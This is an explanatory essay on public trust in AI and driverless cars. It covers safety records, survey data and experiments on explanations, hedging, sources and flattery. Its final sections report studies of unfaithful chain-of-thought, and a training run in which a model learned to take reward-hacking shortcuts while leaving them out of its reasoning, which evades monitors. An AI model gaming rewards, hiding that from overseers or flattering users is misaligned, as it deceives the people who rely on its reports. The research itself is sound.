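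Part of this asymmetry is good reasoning. Suppose a system is either safe, failing once in 10,000 uses, or unsafe, failing once in 100. A failure is 100 times as likely if the system is unsafe, so it shifts the odds toward "unsafe" by a factor of 100. A success is nearly as likely either way and shifts the odds back by only about 1 percent, so it takes about 460 successes in a row to cancel one failure. Someone who quickly loses trust in a system that should almost never fail may be well calibrated.

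AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and its surveys show how the asymmetry works outside the laboratory.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The 2018 rise in fear, reported in Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), followed the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona and fits Slovic's claim well. The slow decline after 2023 fits it too. Fear had risen 13 points in one year but fell only 7 over the next two, according to figures in Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). But fear also fell 15 points during 2017, with no famous success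 to explain it. Overall, trust seems to have fallen somewhat faster than it rose, but it was less fragile than Slovic's argument implies.

The industry's worst scandal had no visible effect on this series. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi drove over her and then dragged her, for about 20 feet according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but its chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

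AAA's first survey after the crash found slightly less fear than its previous one. Fear was already high, and many drivers elsewhere in the country may not have heard of Cruise. Regulators' trust did collapse, and they could act on it. A company can often fix a failure of ability, such as the crash, with new software, but Cruise's incomplete account was a failure of integrity, which cast doubt on everything else it had told regulators about safety.

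### A good safety record that few people believe

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has a far better record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. More recent company data covering 271 million miles indicate 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia's (2026) *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

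An independent check also found that Waymo cars crash less often than human drivers. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, reported 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The size of the advantage depends on the city and on which crashes are counted. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the institute found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. For San Francisco, Waymo has published a rate of 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles against 0.39 for human drivers, or about 95 percent fewer. The two San Francisco figures cover crashes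 of different severity, so both could be right. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the record does not show how they would perform elsewhere.

The safety record of driverless cars has not persuaded most Americans that they are safer than human drivers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 Americans, 65 percent thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7 percent thought a driverless car was. More respondents expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries (34 percent) than to reduce them (21 percent). Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71 percent would be uncomfortable riding in one. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, most residents doubted the safety of driverless taxis, according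 to a survey of 1,280 people described in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

Some of this distrust may concern companies other than Waymo. YouGov asked about "a driverless car", and a respondent who had read about Cruise, or about crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, could reasonably rate driverless cars as a group below Waymo's. In YouGov's data, people's illusion that they are above-average drivers seems to play only a small part, although it is a better-known explanation and the one Slotkin (2026) gives in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. When respondents compared a driverless car with one they drove themselves, 72 percent thought the human-driven car safer, only 7 points more than when the driver was an average person.

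Lack of experience probably matters more. Only 5 percent of Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Of those, 40 percent would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Bishop's survey cannot show how much of this gap comes from riding, because confident people are more likely to try it. People may also have objections other than safety. A survey of 2,081 people in March found that many remained reluctant even when asked to imagine completely safe robotaxis (hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*). In YouGov's survey, 59 percent named job losses among human drivers as a disadvantage, as many as named technical malfunctions.

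Driverless cars therefore have strong evidence of safety and an independent check, but little public trust. None of these surveys asked whether respondents knew the crash figures, so they do not prove that people ignore evidence. The conjoint experiment suggests that performance data can change minds when people see them. Trust may be low because the figures never reached most people, or reached them as claims by a company with a commercial interest in the cars.

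### What a clean record can prove

A long run without failures looks like proof of safety, but the length of the run limits what it can establish. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

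(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If an AI model handles 3,000 test requests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. Personal experience is even weaker evidence. Someone who has asked a chatbot 300 medical questions without getting a bad answer can rule out only failure rates above 1 percent, and only if they would have recognised a bad answer.

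In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the probability of getting through a given mile without a death, *R*, was 0.9999999891. They calculated the distance that a driverless fleet would need to cover without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher:

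*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(*R*) ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. One death would raise that distance to around 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

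Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but that does not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver killed someone in a San Francisco crash that involved an empty, stationary Waymo car. The benchmark also includes motorcycles and every kind of road, so it is a poor match for city taxis. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to show that Waymo's cars match them.

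The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. These assumptions may not hold for AI models. Tests may not resemble real use because users deliberately try to make models misbehave, and because some models can recognise a test and may act differently in one. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to restart the count each time, unless it can show that the new model fails no more often than the old one.

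## Whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice

A safety record shows how often a system fails, but someone deciding whether to accept a particular piece of advice needs to know whether that advice is wrong. If explanations helped users tell good advice from bad, the public could to some extent inspect AI for itself and would depend less on auditors and regulators. Most experiments on this use systems that attach an explanation to a recommendation or prediction. The explanation may highlight the words that most influenced the result, list the features of a case with a weight for each, show similar past cases, or give a simple rule. Language models that write out their own reasons raise separate problems.

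### How an explanation is supposed to catch mistakes

Suppose a bank's system advises against a loan and gives the applicant's postcode as the main reason. The loan officer sees that a postcode is a poor reason to refuse someone with a steady income and approves the loan. When the reasons look sound, the officer follows the advice. Explanations used this way would reduce overreliance without causing underreliance.

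This can go wrong at every step. The officer may not read the list, because reading takes effort and the system is usually right. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people seldom analyse each explanation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the system. An officer who does read the list may find nothing wrong, because, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out, an AI can reach a wrong answer for a credible reason. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and an officer who spots the flaw will then reject good advice. An officer who correctly rejects bad advice must still decide the case alone, and may decide it badly.

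People also mean different things by a good explanation. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the system reached its output. An explanation is easy to understand if users can follow it and predict what the system will do in other cases. It is useful for checking if it helps users tell whether a particular answer is right. According to Fok and Weld, researchers have mostly worked on making models easy to interpret and explanations faithful, but neither quality guarantees that a user can check the answer.

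### Clear models and unnoticed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations that were completely faithful to the model and, in one version, very easy to understand. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. The simplest version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. The predicted prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

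In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's prices. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although following the model would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate. Everyone then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. Although anyone who understood the formula had good reason to doubt that price, people who could see it corrected the price less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

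In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, the formula made them worse again, except among those who read a one-sentence warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, which helped people catch the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is the most likely cause, with the formula's numbers drawing attention away from the apartment. They tested only one kind of model on one task, so a doctor or a data scientist might use a formula better.

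Most AI systems are too complex to explain exactly, so developers use separate methods to approximate the reasons for an output. These approximations can be inaccurate, even deliberately so. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that a developer can adjust a model so that standard methods produce very different explanations, with little loss of accuracy. A developer could use this to hide a bias from a regulator instead of removing it. The regulator could not detect the change without the original model or its training data, so the developer's explanation is not verification.

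Faithfulness matters less to a user making a single decision. Fok and Weld compare this to a person who solves a problem by intuition and works out a justification afterwards. A listener can still use the justification to confirm that the answer is right, even though it does not describe how the person found it.

### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one test, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made these participants follow the AI more often, even without thinking, would have raised their score.

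Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

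Every group that had the AI's help was more accurate on average than either people or the AI working alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI alone scored 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommendation scored 88 percent. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations supporting the recommendation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as the new interface did in the 100-case example. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot.

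People seem to treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much users trusted it. Earlier experiments that Fok and Weld cite found that explanations can raise trust whatever their quality. Such trust is unwarranted because it would be just as high if the system were worse.

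The effect may extend to the people who built the system. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a research review, describes a study in which people who found a system more explainable also thought better of its engineers' ability, benevolence and integrity. This was only an association, and people who already trust the engineers may be more likely to rate their system as explainable. But if the effect is real, a company could improve its reputation for integrity by adding explanations that don't let users check anything.

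### Making people think first

An interface might make people who skip over explanations stop and think. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The researchers call these measures cognitive forcing.

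| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance, but people who used it still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI. It made almost no difference to the overall score. Judging from the figures, the share who found the ingredient when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent, which cancelled out the gain on the other meals. Forced reflection would therefore be most useful where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

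Participants who trusted the AI and liked using it more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants also found the system more complex when it made them reflect. A company that chose the interface users said they preferred could easily end up with the one that led to more overreliance.

The benefits also varied with how much people enjoy hard thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. Those who enjoy it became significantly better at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong, but the others did not. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient alone.

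### Results across many studies

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

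Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, and the AI was 73 percent accurate at both. At identifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow its advice every time. People who are good at a task are probably also good at recognising bad advice about it, while novices, including most of the public, often miss it.

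Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents update automatically (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone.

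That result is more favourable to explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people judge advice, because people would also improve on their unaided performance if they just followed an AI that outperforms them more often. The analysis was also exploratory, and the studies that used explanations may have differed from the others in ways that account for the result.

Some individual studies have found a benefit. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople interpreting radiology reports made more accurate final decisions when the AI's advice came with an explanation. Testing an explanation's effect requires a group that sees the advice without it, because otherwise any improvement from the advice could easily be credited to the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group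 and found that the AI's prediction improved accuracy, but adding an explanation made no significant difference.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it.

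Five studies tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI by asking 731 people to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to the exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path cut through a wall. The highlighted path did not reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in large ones, which took much more work to solve. A written list of turns was laborious to follow, so it did not reduce overreliance. It did not increase it either, so an explanation does not always make people more trusting. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong suggestions. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

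A simple calculation shows how effort and reward interact. Suppose it takes *s* seconds to solve a maze and *c* seconds to check the AI's path, and the AI is right with probability *p*. Let *V* be the cost of a wrong answer, measured as the number of seconds of work a person would do to avoid it. Someone who follows the AI without checking loses (1 − *p*)*V* on average. Someone who checks every path, and solves the maze only when the path is wrong, spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*s*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

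*V* > *c*/(1 − *p*) + *s*

With no path to check, the only way to avoid errors is to solve every maze, which is worthwhile when *V* > *s*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and a maze takes two minutes to solve, the results are:

| What the AI provides | Time to check | Checking or solving is worthwhile if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 120 seconds (solving the maze) | 600 seconds |
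| A highlighted path | 10 seconds | 170 seconds |
| A written list of turns | 100 seconds | 620 seconds |

The highlighted path makes checking worthwhile at much lower stakes. The written list does not help, because ignoring it and solving the maze would be quicker. The formula also shows why people check a more accurate AI less. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time, even the highlighted path would be worth checking only if an error meant losing more than 1,120 seconds. Overreliance can therefore be a reasonable response to a tedious check, although the user may have much less at stake than the patient or loan applicant affected by the decision.

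### When an explanation makes an answer easy to verify

Fok and Weld go further, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. They sorted 29 tests from earlier papers by whether the explanation made this possible. In the five tests where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce this result without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tests.

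A maze fits their argument well because it is hard to solve but easy to check. A user can trace the highlighted path, accept the answer if the path is clear, and solve the maze themselves only if the path crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is less accurate than the user. If the path crosses a wall, the AI has failed to support its answer, but the answer could still be right, since another route to the same exit may exist. A single path would also not be enough if the user wanted to know which of three exits was nearest. The AI would have to show the shortest path to each.

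A cited passage can work in the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Highlighting fails when the question is whether a film review is positive. An AI might wrongly call a review positive and highlight its enthusiastic opening, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The user has to read the whole review to discover the error, so the AI hasn't saved them the reading it was supposed to.

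A medical risk score is even harder to verify. Bansal and colleagues cite a study in which people predicted hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) with help from an AI that explained its predictions. The study measured how well people and the AI separated patients who would develop the condition from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.66 on their own and 0.78 with the AI and its explanations, which was still below the 0.81 the AI scored alone.

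Suppose such a system gives a patient a 30 percent risk and names a low oxygen reading and high body weight as the main reasons. A doctor can confirm both facts but cannot tell from them whether the risk is 30 percent rather than 10 or 50. The patient's outcome will not settle the question either, because a correct score of 30 percent means that about three in ten such patients will develop the condition. For the same reason, Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

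An explanation can expose a serious error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But checking whether a 30 percent risk score is accurate requires following many patients who received that score and counting how many develop the condition. A doctor and patient can't do this with a single case, so they depend on a study by someone else.

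## How the wording and stated reasoning of language models affect trust

A language model can defend almost any answer in fluent prose, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes asking ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. ChatGPT supplied a paragraph of supporting detail every time. The highlights and feature lists that older systems attach to their recommendations are meant to show how the system reached its output. A language model's explanation is simply more output, and it may give good reasons for an answer that the model reached in some other way. The explanation can therefore mislead readers about how likely the answer is to be right and how the model reached it.

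### What the model's probabilities show and what users believe

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, but users normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Across two experiments, they showed 301 people the questions and the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced.

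In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations did not convey most of it to readers.

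Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences, giving larger bands more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a user is 90 percent confident in each of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50 percent confident in each of another 40, of which 20 are right. The user's confidence is 30 points too high for the first group and accurate for the second, so the average error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 points. With GPT-3.5, the error was about 29 points, mostly from overconfidence, and it was the same whether or not people thought they knew the subject.

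The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence in the models. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People used to chatbots that do better on everyday questions would naturally have overestimated their accuracy. But that would not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

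In the second experiment, people believed GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) more than its short ones (median 34 words), and the short ones more than a statement of only the answer and the model's confidence. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations than with no explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that a model writes its explanation after it has committed to an answer, so the most probable continuation may be a confident defence of that answer.

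### Whether hedging helps

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. People were much less confident in answers whose explanations began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident when the explanation began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose hedges matched its real confidence by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to agree. In those cases, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

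However, participants' own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time. An honest "I am not sure" is useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert, but participants had to rely on their own knowledge, which was usually more limited than the model's.

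By default, models' hedges do not reliably reflect their uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models favoured decisive answers and hedged little, and a 2023 study in which their stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of the explanation's quality. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews more recent research and reports that hedging words still do not match a model's internal confidence. Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer would make a model sound humbler, but it would lower trust in right and wrong answers alike.

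### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, and showed them a fictional AI's answer to each one. Half of the answers from the AI, called Theta, were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The first three rows of the table are based on the experiment, and the last applies the same rates to an AI that is right 90 percent of the time.

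| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct decisions, half of answers right | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct decisions, 90% of answers right | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, but people shown sources still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. People followed wrong answers unusually often in every condition because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

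The best design depends on how often the AI is right. Sources alone did best in the experiment. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, sources and an explanation together would do better once the AI was right more than about 57 percent of the time. A designer might therefore reasonably keep the explanations, although they would still make the AI's remaining errors harder to catch.

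Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. This fits the idea that people check only when the benefit justifies the effort, since participants had little to gain from checking. Some treated the links as a reason to believe the answer, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and ChatGPT invented some. People who never click would then trust answers more because of sources that are inaccurate or do not exist.

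People also followed answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People followed 69.7 percent of those answers, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. Better writing would remove this warning sign even if the answer did not improve.

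### Flattery and a human-like manner

The way a chatbot talks can raise people's trust in it even when its competence stays the same. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how flattering answers affected people who described a conflict with someone else. Flattery made them more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. It also raised their trust in the AI's performance by 0.44 points and their moral trust in it by 0.55. A human-like manner raised moral trust by 0.44 points but had no clear effect on trust in performance. An AI that was both flattering and human-like gained about 0.45 points of moral trust, roughly the same as with either quality alone.

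Moral trust resembles a belief in someone's benevolence and integrity. A warm tone is no evidence of either, because a company can choose the tone without changing how it treats its customers.

Ordinary chatbots may already show some of this effect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a default model with a version designed to be objective and two designed to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.26 for the default and 3.73 for the objective version. The default's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either flattering version. People may have liked the default's helpfulness or found the objective version blunt, so this does not prove that the default was flattering them. But a company tuning its model to maximise users' trust would have had no reason to choose the objective version.

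Flattery also affects how well people judge themselves. Earlier research cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that it makes users more confident. Agreeing with the AI can then keep them from noticing bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the trust of people who read flawed chains of reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. They were much better at spotting contradictions and made-up facts than omissions. Missing omissions is a serious weakness if a model's account of its reasoning leaves out the factor that decided the answer.

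### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that they do this because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. The model writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input to the next step, much as a person uses scrap paper for a hard sum. Some of the text is therefore part of the computation, but the chain of thought is not fully faithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

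Researchers don't know a model's true reasons for an answer, but they can plant a reason and check whether the model reports it. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it. Another AI model then reads the first model's reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the model acknowledges this.

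In early 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers in only 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Young later tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the models' stated reasoning acknowledged them in 7,161 of those cases (69.7 percent). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

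These figures do not show that models became more faithful after 2025. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model, but the newer study used more explicit hints and probably a more lenient judge, and the model may have changed. The method of judging made a large difference even when the answers were the same. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three AI models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. Under that method, the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent, moving it from seventh place to first. The public could therefore learn very little from a single published "faithfulness score" unless everyone used the same test.

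How often influential hints were acknowledged in the reasoning also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9 percent for those that cited an expert's opinion. It was lowest, at 35.5 percent, when the hint was a statement that the model had given the same answer before. Pressure to agree with someone, which is common in ordinary conversations, seems to be among the influences most likely to be missing from stated reasoning.

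People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) is sceptical of stated reasoning, but it cites a paper that criticises the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model might use a hint to decide which option to examine first and then accurately report the examination. The test can also err the other way, because a passage can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

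### How a penalty made shortcuts harder to see

Developers reward models in training for completing tasks, and models sometimes learn to earn the reward by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. They often mention the shortcut openly in their chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

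According to Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The 61 percent fall was in how often terms associated with shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

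In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. One small run is enough to show that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be in other models.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving and trusted it more, because the reasoning contained far less about cheating, even though the model was probably cheating more. Reasoning that looks better to a reader can therefore be worse evidence of whether a model deserves trust. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

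### What stated reasoning is still good for

A model's stated reasoning can help a reader check an answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually influenced the model. But a reader who is judging the model's conduct wants to know what those influences were.

Even incomplete reasoning can help with this. Suppose one solution in ten contains a shortcut, and a monitor catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions, with no false alarms. If the reasoning leaves out 11.2 percent of shortcuts, a solution that passes the monitor has about a 1.2 percent chance of containing one. If it leaves out 36.4 percent, the chance is about 3.9 percent. The penalty in Google's run would have roughly tripled this risk, but it would still have been well below the 10 percent risk without a monitor. The reasoning is strong evidence of a shortcut when it mentions one, but much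 weaker evidence that there was none when it doesn't.

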